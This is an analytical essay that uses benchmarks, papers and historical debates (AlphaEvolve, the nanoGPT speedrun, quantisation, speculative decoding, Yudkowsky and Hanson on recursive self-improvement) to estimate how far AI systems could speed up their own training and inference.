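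The largest gain over expert libraries in these tests was on the forward kernel for gated delta networks, which ended up about twice as fast. Engineers have had less time to tune that operation than ordinary attention, where the best total gain was 29%.

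## How much faster did the whole system become?

A faster kernel helps an AI company only if it shortens a training run or makes the finished model cheaper to use. Few companies have published both the speedup of a kernel and the speedup of the training run, but Google has done so for its Gemini models.

### One kernel in Gemini's training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that optimises programs much as the kernel-writing systems do, using Gemini models to propose changes. The system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made an important kernel 23% faster and so cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

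We can use Amdahl's law to calculate how much of the training time the kernel took. A kernel that runs 1.23 times faster takes 18.7% less time. That saving was 1% of the whole run, so the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of the original training time (0.01/0.187). Even if the kernel had taken no time at all, training would have been only 1.06 times faster. Making the kernel 100 times faster would have had almost the same effect.

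The inputs to this calculation are rough. If Google rounded a figure between 0.5% and 1.5% to 1%, the kernel took between 3% and 8% of the time, and the limit is at most 1.09. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the improvement was in the kernel's running time. If he meant that the time fell by 23%, the kernel's share was about 4.3% and the limit is 1.05.

AlphaEvolve's other gains at Google were also small relative to the whole. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system also made one version of an attention kernel up to 32.5% faster, but Google did not report the effect on a whole model's speed. At Google's size, saving 1% of a training run is worth a lot of money. The kernel work also took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of engineers' time.

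A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported more results but no new figure for Gemini's training time. At Google, the system reduced the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got a speedup of about 4 times in both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms. These gains were larger than Google's, most likely because engineers had tuned these models less than Gemini, though neither company's baseline is public.

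### Rewriting all of the training code

In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write whole training frameworks from scratch, rather than just kernels. A training framework is the software that divides a model and its data among many chips, passes results between them, calls the kernels and updates the weights. Most developers use a general one such as Megatron-LM, which has to work for many models and machines. The agents instead wrote each framework for a single model on a single type of chip.

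The agent's framework first has to reproduce the existing framework's results bit for bit, including every intermediate value that the tests record. In one build on eight GPUs, this exact copy ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agent can then merge and reorder operations as long as the model learns equally well. For example, Megatron-LM goes through every weight three times at the end of a training step, while the agent's version does so once.

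He and colleagues measured the results by utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program uses. The last column of the table is 100% divided by the new utilisation, which is the largest further speedup possible for the same arithmetic on the same chips.

| Model and chip | Existing framework | AI-written framework | Gain | Largest possible further speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
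| Qwen3 0.6B, Nvidia | 42.4% | 46.2% | 9.1% | 2.2 times |
| MiniCPM4 0.5B, Nvidia | 43.9% | 46.1% | 4.9% | 2.2 times |
| MiniCPM5 1B, Nvidia | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% | 2.0 times |
| MiniCPM4 8B, Nvidia | 48.7% | 51.2% | 5.2% | 2.0 times |
| MiniCPM5 16B, Nvidia | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% | 3.6 times |
| MiniCPM5 1B, Huawei | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% | 2.2 times |
| MiniCPM5 130M, Huawei | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 3.3 times |

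(B and M stand for billions and millions of weights.)

The gains were largest where the existing framework made the poorest use of the chips. In three longer tests, models trained with the agents' frameworks scored on average within one percentage point of models trained with the existing ones. So these are real speedups of the whole job, and they are much larger than the 1% from a single Gemini kernel.

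Even the least efficient existing framework used 23% of the chips' peak rate, so no rewrite could have made it more than 4.3 times faster without changing the arithmetic. For the Nvidia models, which ran at close to 50% of peak, the limit was about 2 times.

Most of the chips' computing time went to a few kernels. In a separate run with the 0.5-billion-weight model, matrix multiplications took 55.9% of that time and attention took 16.6%. The agent wrote new kernels for both, which raised the utilisation of the whole run from 41.66% to 44.13%, a relative gain of 5.9%. Even if the matrix multiplications had become 100 times faster, the computing as a whole would have become only 2.2 times faster.

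### Training code that leaves more room

In Anthropic's test, Claude's average speedup of some small-scale training code rose from about 3 to about 52 times in a year. That looks very different, but the same reasoning about utilisation applies. If the arithmetic stayed the same, code that became 52 times faster must have used less than 2% of the machine's peak rate at the start. Otherwise, Claude must have trained the model with less arithmetic or faster arithmetic. Either way, the starting code left far more room for improvement than the frameworks that companies use for their largest models.

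Anthropic's figures for the company as a whole are much lower. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about 4 times as much, and Anthropic suspects this is somewhat high too. As the amount of code grew, reviewing it became a bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as an example of Amdahl's law.

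### Dozens of changes to one small model

The best public record of a training run becoming many times faster is the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in May 2024. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a small language model, with about as many weights as the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, until it predicts unseen web text to a fixed standard. The fastest run holds the record. The starting program, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes.

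By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31 times. In June, Recursive, a group that uses AI for AI research, lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to an announcement on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page. The total speedup is now about 35 times.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records. These records changed nearly every part of the training process, including the model's design, its attention mechanism, the kernels, and the optimiser, which is the rule for updating the weights. The average record made the run about 4.6% faster. Each record is a time for the whole run, so the gains multiply.

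One contestant got a 30% speedup by doing little more than switching to a new PyTorch feature for attention. Shallow and moderately difficult changes like this account for a factor of about 21 out of the 31. Some of the other changes were original research, such as Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun and later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer arithmetic operations, according to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, in which Gundlach used AI models to estimate how many operations each record needed. Everything else, including better kernels and lower precision, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Karpathy's program already had fast, fused kernels, so there was little left to gain from improving them. According to a description archived by Ecosyste.ms, an early version of the speedrun code reached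 the target with 5 billion tokens of text instead of 10 billion. Halving the number of tokens halves the work of every kernel, which no change to a single kernel could do.

The record has fallen more slowly since the early months. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had reached 3 minutes by January 2025, a speedup of 15 times in about eight months. Over the next 17 months, they gained only a further factor of 2.3. Individual improvements can be very small. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before a change to the attention mechanism took 0.6 seconds off the record.

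From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR (2026) also estimated that each further 1% speedup takes roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,400. METR was surprised that the effort behind each record had stayed fairly steady since January 2025. If that continued, another hundredfold speedup would take 463 such gains and about 7,400 hours, less than four years of full-time work for one person. That would be little work for such a large speedup, but the estimate assumes that the gains never get harder to achieve. The timed run also includes loading data and preparing the kernels, which take up a growing share of the time as training gets shorter.

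METR then gave AI agents the code from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on the experiment. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make gains, but these were noise in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments took up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but doubts that a better one would have found a much larger speedup. A different model achieved the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the gap must come from the starting code, which dozens of people had already spent two years improving.

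### Could frontier models gain as much?

The speedrun covers far more of the training process than a kernel benchmark does, so it is a reasonable place to look for clues about larger models. An optimist could start from the early fifteenfold gain, suppose that larger models benefit even more, and conclude that the most advanced models might still improve by something like a hundredfold. Gundlach thinks the computation needed for training could fall by several more orders of magnitude, especially if researchers can make bigger changes to a model's design.

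But much of the speedrun's progress was catching up with existing work. METR found that ideas taken directly from existing papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7. Ideas that contestants adapted substantially account for another factor of 3.0, and new inventions for only 1.6. Leading AI companies presumably used most of the existing ideas already. Without the ideas taken directly, training would have become 4.8 times faster in almost two years.

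Not every trick works on a larger model, either. Contestants can adjust settings, such as how quickly the weights change, to suit one small model and one target. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the changes are unlikely to scale. When Gundlach compared models of 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, the gains looked similar, though slightly larger for the smaller model. That is encouraging, but the largest models are much bigger than either, and developers train them differently.

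The rules also fix the training data, which AI companies put a lot of effort into improving, so the speedrun understates what is possible at the frontier. However, AI companies have been increasing both their computing power and their research staff several-fold each year to keep efficiency improving at its usual rate. They would not have needed to do this if their training code still had many large gains that were easy to find.

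### How long a factor of 100 takes

Over longer periods, training has already become about a hundred times more efficient. METR cites two estimates of the total gain since 2019 for a small GPT-2-style model. One is a 707-fold reduction in training time on the same hardware, and the other is a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost. These totals are far apart, but in both analyses the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

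Estimates for larger models are higher. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic efficiency was increasing about sixfold a year. The table shows how long a hundredfold gain would take at each rate.

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Time for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, May 2024 to June 2026 | 5.5 times | 2.7 years |
| Speedrun, January 2025 to June 2026 | 1.8 times | 7.7 years |
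| GPT-2-style training since 2019, by Gundlach's estimate | 1.6 times | 9.7 years |
| The same, including better use of data | 2.2 times | 5.8 years |
| Recent AI models, by Ho and colleagues' estimate | 6 times | 2.6 years |

These rates don't show how many discoveries produced the gains. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain to many small changes, and the speedrun's 77 records are consistent with this. But Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the progress, and that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that help more as models grow, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither of Epoch AI's explanations resembles optimising a hot spot, because better data or a new design changes how much work the whole system has to do.

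### Did progress speed up in 2026?

AI companies first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76.

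In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Training did not necessarily become seven times more efficient, because a model's loss also falls when the company uses more computation to train it. The losses alone can't show how much of the change came from better methods.

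In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers an ordinary explanation for the change: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though thezvi, who reports this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

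The same data show that this measure tracks ability only loosely. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes a falling loss curve for that company too. It notes that loss does not depend on this later training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

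OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. The company attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, but says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

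## How much could a neural network save in its own thinking?

The early forecasts were about an AI made of readable code, with modules it could improve one at a time. Most of what a trained neural network can do depends on its weights, which nobody can read like code. The code that runs the network is short and mostly multiplies those weights by other numbers. A network that rewrote this code well would run faster, but it would usually need more training to change its answers.

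Matrix multiplication is the obvious part of a neural network to optimise. Nvidia's engineers, in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), found that it takes about 70% of the running time for Llama-3 405B, a large language model. If it took no time, the model would run 3.3 times as fast. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses only part of its network for each token, the share is under 50%, so the same change would make the model less than twice as fast. Engineers have also already tuned the code for matrix multiplication more than any other part.

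### The utilisation ceiling

As with the AI-written training frameworks, utilisation limits the speedup from better code that runs the same operations on the same chip. A program that starts at 40% utilisation can become at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times faster. A hundredfold speedup would require a program that starts at 1% or less.

Engineers measure utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed each second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the chip's peak rate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the prediction, and the other four are used to calculate how to change the weights.

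*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 40% as the figure to exceed in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 43% and 41% for a family of open language models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports about 38% for a much larger model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports lower figures.

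| Training run | Utilisation | Limit on gains from better code |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 43% | 2.3 times |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 41% | 2.4 times |
| Tao and colleagues, 1.2 trillion weights | 38% | 2.6 times |
| Beam, main training, running steadily | 21% | 4.8 times |
| Beam, main training, including slow restarts | 18% | 5.6 times |
| Beam, training on very long texts | 7.7% | 13 times |

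The last row probably overstates the room for improvement, because Reflection leaves the core arithmetic of attention out of its count. The omission hardly matters for short texts but matters a lot for very long ones. Tao and colleagues' figure understates the room for improvement, because they did some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers but the 38% is relative to the chip's lower peak for 16-bit numbers.

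Beam's training also shows that the busiest kernel isn't always the one to fix. A kernel that rescales rows of numbers occupied so much of each chip that it delayed the exchange of data between chips. Reflection replaced it with another existing kernel, and each training step took 10% less time.

No real program reaches a chip's peak rate for long. Tao and colleagues timed one very large 16-bit matrix multiplication on an Nvidia B300 at 24.7 milliseconds, or about 63% of peak. If that is the best the chip can do, a run at 40% of peak could speed up by only about 1.6 times. When they filled the weight matrix with zeros, the same multiplication took 21% less time. They suspect that zeros use less power and so let the chip run at a higher clock speed, but they didn't test this. Peak figures can be too high or too low. In *LLMQ* (2025), one Nvidia chip reached only three-quarters of its advertised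 rate on a large multiplication, while another reached 108%.

The ceiling applies only while the operations stay the same, so larger gains have to come from using operations that take less time, or fewer of them. For example, the tests in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) use 4-bit numbers but compare the speed with the chip's 16-bit peak, so the measured utilisation can exceed 100%.

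### Why generating text uses so little of the chip

Utilisation is far lower when a model writes. Each new token needs one multiplication and one addition for each weight, and a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does about one operation for every byte it reads, when it could do more than a hundred in that time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* explains that utilisation is higher when a model reads a prompt, because the chip can process many tokens together.

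In the chip models in *LIMINAL* (2025), arithmetic utilisation is 1% or less when a system serves few users. The chip could use the spare capacity to work on many more answers at once, but this wouldn't make a single answer arrive a hundred times sooner, because the chip would still have to read the weights for every token.

*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) describes an audio model that produced 52.7 tokens a second on one Nvidia chip when it handled its work sequentially, at 0.096% utilisation. With software that batches the work, it produced 5,694.5 tokens a second on the same chip, at 9.95%. Total output rose 108 times, though from a very slow baseline. A mind that made the same change could follow about a hundred trains of thought at once, but none of them would be a hundred times faster. Commercial services already batch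 their users' requests, so they have made most of this saving.

### Fewer bits per number

If memory traffic limits a network's speed, storing each weight in fewer bits makes it faster. Engineers divide a block of weights by a shared scale and round each result to the nearest of a few allowed values. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, so a weight takes up an average of 4.5 bits instead of 16 bits.

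Reflection tested three versions of Beam on eight chips. For the 4-bit version, Reflection converted only the parts of the network that hold most of the weights.

| Version of Beam | Typical benchmark score, relative to 16-bit | Tokens a second for each of 8 requests | Output per chip at 50 tokens a second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 126 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 99.93% | 128 | 1.5 times |
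| 4-bit | 98.98% | 199 | 4.2 times |

With eight requests running, the 4-bit version answers each user 1.6 times faster. The 4.2-times gain is in a chip's total output when each user gets 50 tokens a second, because the 4-bit version can serve many more people before their speed drops that low.

The 4-bit version scores almost the same as the original, but it sometimes chooses different tokens. On 2.1 million tokens of test text, its first choice for the next token matched the original's 96.8% of the time. It scored lower than the original on 16 of 22 benchmarks and higher on four, though some of those differences were due to chance. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from Nvidia, reports a similarly small loss, with 4-bit versions typically keeping 99.4 to 99.5% of the original score across 35 benchmarks.

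The speedup from lower precision depends heavily on the model and its software. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), lower precision raised the peak output of three models by 1.26, 1.59 and 2.97 times. The savings are also limited, because even a model with one bit per weight would move only 16 times less data than a 16-bit model.

### Using only part of the network

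A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks 4 experts out of 128, the other 97% are unused for that token. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion weights at a time, about 21 times fewer than a dense model of the same size, which uses all of them.

The saving for the same ability is less than 21-fold, because a dense model might do as well with far fewer weights. Nvidia's engineers estimate that training costs about a tenth as much as it does for a dense model of equal quality. That is still the largest single saving here, but running the model adds work. The system has to store every expert and send each token to the chips that hold the right ones. In DeepSeek-V3, this traffic could take up to 60% of training time before engineers optimised it. In Tao and colleagues' early tests, adding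 experts slowed training even though the useful work per token barely changed.

A dense mind couldn't simply switch to this design. Tao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers copied parts of a trained dense model into several experts and continued training. The converted model started ahead, but a sparse model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead after about 600 billion. For a long training run, the mind would do better to train a replacement from scratch, but the replacement would learn its own weights and wouldn't give the same answers.

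### Letting a small model write the draft

Speculative decoding makes a model faster without changing its answers. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. The large model keeps the predicted tokens before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself.

The rule for rejecting guesses gives every word exactly the same probability of being chosen as it would have if the large model worked alone. Suppose the small model gives the word "cat" a probability of 60% and the large model gives it 30%. When the small model guesses "cat", the large model accepts it half the time. After a rejection, the large model draws a replacement from the words to which the small model gave a lower probability than it did.

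How much this saves depends on how often the guesses survive. Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, uses a standard formula for the average number of tokens from a pass with k guesses, if each guess has the same chance a of surviving:

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

If the small model makes seven guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, one pass of the large model produces about 4.2 tokens on average. As the number of guesses grows, that average approaches 1/(1 − a), where a is the chance that a guess is right, or 5 in this case. A 100-fold speedup would require a small model that guessed right 99% of the time and took no time to run, and a large model that could check any number of guesses as fast as one.

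Beam's small model has 1.93 billion weights and makes seven guesses at a time. In Reflection's tests, each pass produced 4.38 tokens on average, and single requests ran from 1.96 times faster for general chat to 3.03 times faster for school mathematics. With eight layers instead of five, the small model had 2.8% more guesses accepted in one test, but it took longer to run, and the whole system ran only 0.5% faster.

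Speculative decoding can work poorly on mixture-of-experts models because neighbouring tokens may need different experts, so checking several tokens at once means reading more weights (*Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts*, 2025). The size of this effect has varied between tests. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, tested ten such models and found that recent ones did better than expected with few users, partly because neighbouring tokens often share experts. But when Lan tried speculative decoding with one popular program on an Apple computer, ordinary decoding was fastest for 33 of 37 prompts. That program multiplies each token by its experts separately, so it gains nothing when tokens share experts.

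### Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one

In distillation, engineers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, then use it in place of the large one. The small model uses less computation per token, but its answers differ from the large model's and it is usually less capable, especially on problems unlike those in its training.

Beam's small model learned in a similar way, from text that Beam had written. It could never match Beam on its own, but it doesn't have to in speculative decoding, because Beam rejects its bad guesses. A mind could use the same arrangement for its own shortcuts, as long as checking an answer takes much less computation than producing one.

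It's hard to say how much distillation saves at equal ability. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) suggest distillation as one reason prices have fallen fastest for models that score highly on hard science questions. Their estimate of algorithmic progress combines the effects of distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, so it can't show what each contributes.

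### Why the savings do not multiply

For one user of Beam, lower precision gives a speedup of about 1.6 times, and speculative decoding a further 2 to 3 times. Reflection measured the second gain on the 4-bit version, so it is fair to multiply the two, which gives roughly 3 to 5 times. It would not be fair to multiply 21 times from Beam's experts, 4.2 from lower precision and 3 from speculative decoding to get about 265, because the 21 compares Beam with a dense model that might be more able, the 4.2 is a gain in total output, and the 3 is the speedup for a single request on the most favourable task.

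Some optimisations also save time on the same step, so their gains overlap. In *NarrowSpec* (2026), converting a small drafting model to 4 bits made text generation 1.07 times faster. The same conversion made generation only 1.02 times faster with a drafting model half as wide, and slightly slower with one a quarter as wide. Drafting with the narrower models already took so little time that there was little left to save, while the lower precision still made their guesses worse.

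In the desktop tests, the gains from extra hardware also overlapped with the gains from using fewer bits. Adding a second computer made the 16-bit version of a small Llama model 1.66 times faster, but the 4-bit version only 1.36 times faster.

### Turning repeated reasoning into a program or a habit

None of this depends on what the network is thinking about. The closest it can come to speeding up a frequently used thought is to avoid working it out from scratch each time.

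Suppose a model often has to count the working days between two dates, and spends 2,000 tokens reasoning about it each time. It could instead write a small program and run it with a 20-token command, which is 100 times fewer tokens. If writing and testing the program takes 20,000 tokens, the model will have saved tokens overall after 11 such questions. The program might also be more reliable than the reasoning. But if date questions account for 30% of all the tokens the model writes, the program reduces the total by a factor of only about 1.4.

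Programs suit tasks with clear rules. People are very slow at large logic puzzles, for example, but have written programs that solve them enormously faster. Most of what a model does is harder to reduce to rules, so it would have to form something more like a habit. Reflection trained Beam to form such habits by rewarding correct solutions and penalising tokens beyond a set budget. On a software engineering test, Beam first learned to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, and later also learned to use extra tokens to solve more of them. A habit isn't guaranteed to give the same answer as the reasoning it replaces, and a model trained to be brief could drop a check that it occasionally needs.

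Reusing stored results is safer. When an agent works through a long coding task, each request repeats most of the previous one, so the system can keep the results of processing the repeated text. In the 393 recorded sessions that Reflection replayed, about 95% of the input had already been processed and stored. The system only had to read the rest, though writing the answer took as long as before.

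### Are brains and chips already close to the limit?

How much more a network could save depends on how far today's networks are from the best possible design. Yudkowsky believed that the human brain falls short of what physics allows by a factor of about a million. In 2023 Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, argued that brains and modern chips are already near a Pareto frontier, where improving one thing, such as energy use, means worsening another, such as size or speed.

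If the brain uses 10 watts to perform 100 trillion operations a second at its synapses (the connections between neurons), each operation takes a ten-trillionth of a joule. Cannell argues that conventional computer hardware could not work reliably on a millionth of that, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Hardware that never erased information might avoid this limit, but Cannell expects it to need enormous sacrifices elsewhere, such as in size.

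For software, Cannell points out that evolution tried neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar designs, which AI researchers then rediscovered. Cannell adds that video game programmers took only a few years to get nearly all the performance they could from each new generation of hardware. So Cannell thinks a sudden software gain of many factors of ten is unlikely. Cannell allows for a few factors of ten "here or there", but expects AI to need much of that just to reach human level.

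Several replies argued that efficient hardware doesn't imply limited ability. Einstein's brain used about as much energy as anyone else's, yet he contributed far more to physics. If the brains of other animals are efficient too, efficiency can't explain why people can do so much more than chimpanzees. Cannell answered the second point by saying that human brains are scaled-up primate brains, and that language let people pool what they learned, a change that can happen only once. Critics doubted that it was the last such change, since AIs could copy themselves or share knowledge directly.

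The energy argument limits how little energy each operation can use, but not how few operations a thought needs. The history of training is evidence that networks can need far fewer, since the cost of training a GPT-2-style model has fallen by a factor of about 75 or more since 2019. Heavily tuned kernels fit Cannell's view much better. One person who replied expected software to improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before hardware became the limit, and expected a gain of around a hundredfold to take 6 to 12 months. Cannell's argument doesn't rule out that pace, but it would be much faster than any improvement recorded so far.

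### What falling prices show

Prices provide a rough check on the combined effect of these savings. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

Part of that fall comes from shrinking profit margins and better hardware rather than better software. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost because any company can run them. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, which cuts the cost of the same computation by about 30% a year. The table splits the yearly fall into factors that multiply to the total.

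| Source of the yearly price fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and margins | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

At 3.2 times a year, a hundredfold saving from algorithms would take about four years. The 90% range for that rate is 1.5 to 6.8 times a year, so the saving could take between 2.4 and 11 years. The estimate also depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, they found no fall on the science questions after allowing for hardware.

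In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines the science estimate with three based on training to get a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a factor of 100 would take about five years. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten.

Meanwhile, the cost of getting the best available score on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because developers built larger models and had them reason for longer.

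## Do the gains compound when the part made faster is the optimiser?

An AI system that speeds up a kernel or a training run usually improves something other than itself. A self-modifying mind could also improve its own optimiser, the part that finds and tests improvements. Each gain might then make the next one larger or quicker to achieve, and even a small first gain could compound into a 100-fold speedup.

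### The compiler that compiles itself

An optimising compiler is a program, so it can optimise its own code. Suppose the compiler takes 60 seconds to translate its source code, and the new copy, which contains better machine code, does the same job in 20. If the new copy translates the source code again, it follows the same rules and produces the same output, so the compiler becomes three times faster once and then stops improving.

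Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, used self-optimising compilers to show that a program can improve itself without getting better at improving itself. He described a possible exception, a compiler with so many possible optimisations to search that it always runs out of time and uses whatever it has found. A faster version would search further in the same time. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second might make it 24% faster than the original and the third 24.8%, but the total would never pass 25%, because each extra gain is a fifth of the one before. Even this assumes that searching 20% longer finds 20% more, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic.

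Lenat's EURISKO could change much more than its speed, because it could revise its own rules of thumb. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and changed it to investigate cases close to the extremes. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a person before. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people find good changes without trying huge numbers of bad ones.

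Tim Tyler, who had worked on tools that reorganise code automatically, disagreed. Tyler thought machines were gaining this kind of knowledge in thousands of tiny steps, and pointed out that programmers already use these tools to reorganise the tools' own code. Chip engineers likewise use computers to design faster computers.

In a follow-up essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky accepted that such loops exist but doubted that they were strong. He compared the self-optimising compiler to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest. Growth compounds only if the investor keeps putting the interest into more bonds. His test for a strong loop was to increase the output artificially and see how much the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had received computers from ten years in the future, chips would have doubled in power every 17 months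 instead of every 18. One reader objected that engineers couldn't design modern chips on old computers at all. Yudkowsky replied that they could connect many old computers together, but he had no figures from Intel.

He contrasted this with an imaginary world in which the engineers, and everyone else, run as software on the chips they make. The first doubling takes 18 months. Everyone then thinks twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. If y is the total thinking time so far and t is calendar time, then

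dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. With these doubling times, that happens after three years.

Yudkowsky did not think this could really happen, and he considered faster minds less interesting than smarter ones. Hanson replied that growth factors can reinforce each other without making growth accelerate, and that the model left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include.

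### The equations of 1998

The two had agreed on a more general model ten years earlier, in an exchange that Yudkowsky (1998), in *Fwd: AI big wins*, passed on to a mailing list. Hanson wrote the equations to check that he had understood Yudkowsky's argument. Let P be the AI's computing power, O its optimisation (the speed and size of its code) and I its intelligence (what it can do with code, or invent). If the AI spends fractions a, b and c of its time on improving each of them, their rates of change are

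P′ = a × A(P, O, I)

O′ = b × B(P, O, I)

I′ = c × C(P, O, I)

The functions A, B and C each give the rate of improvement from working full-time on one quantity. Yudkowsky replied "Exactly", but he thought an AI's intelligence determines how good a chip it can design, which is different from how much it can improve on existing chips. An AI might design working chips and still make no progress if people's chips were better. Similarly, AI agents wrote working kernels that ran slower than those written by Arm's engineers.

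Yudkowsky expected computing power to stay roughly fixed until late in the process. The AI would raise its intelligence until it got stuck, optimise its code until it got stuck again, and then repeat the cycle. Its first gain in intelligence would be C(P, O, I). Adding that gain to I and applying C again gives the second gain. The total improvement is the sum of the series.

Neither of them specified the function C, and the outcome depends almost entirely on it. In every row of the table, the first round raises a hypothetical mind's ability by 10% of its starting level. The rows differ in how large each gain is relative to the one before.

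| Each gain, relative to the last | First four gains, as % of the starting level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Levels off at 1.2 times the starting level |
| 0.9 times | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | Levels off at 2 times |
| The same | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Reaches 100 times after 990 rounds |
| 1.2 times | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | Reaches 100 times after 30 rounds |

Yudkowsky argued that the curve would be either flat or sharp for any reasonable function, because the gains either sustain themselves or die out. The third row is an exception, since its gains continue forever but never accelerate. We also can't tell from his equations which row a real AI would be in. Hanson thought that people find the easy, large improvements first, and if an AI improving its own design does the same, its gains will tend to shrink.

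The table counts rounds, not days. If an AI in the first row carried out each round 100 times faster, it would approach its limit 100 times sooner, but the limit would still be 1.2. Speed can raise the limit only if it helps the optimiser find improvements it would otherwise miss.

### Does speed make a better optimiser?

Hall worked out that a human-level mind running 1,000 times faster could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He admitted it was hard not to call such a mind more powerful than a human one. But he distinguished speed from function, because a slow computer can eventually do anything a fast one can, given enough memory. He thought chimpanzees would never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked, so making them faster would not help.

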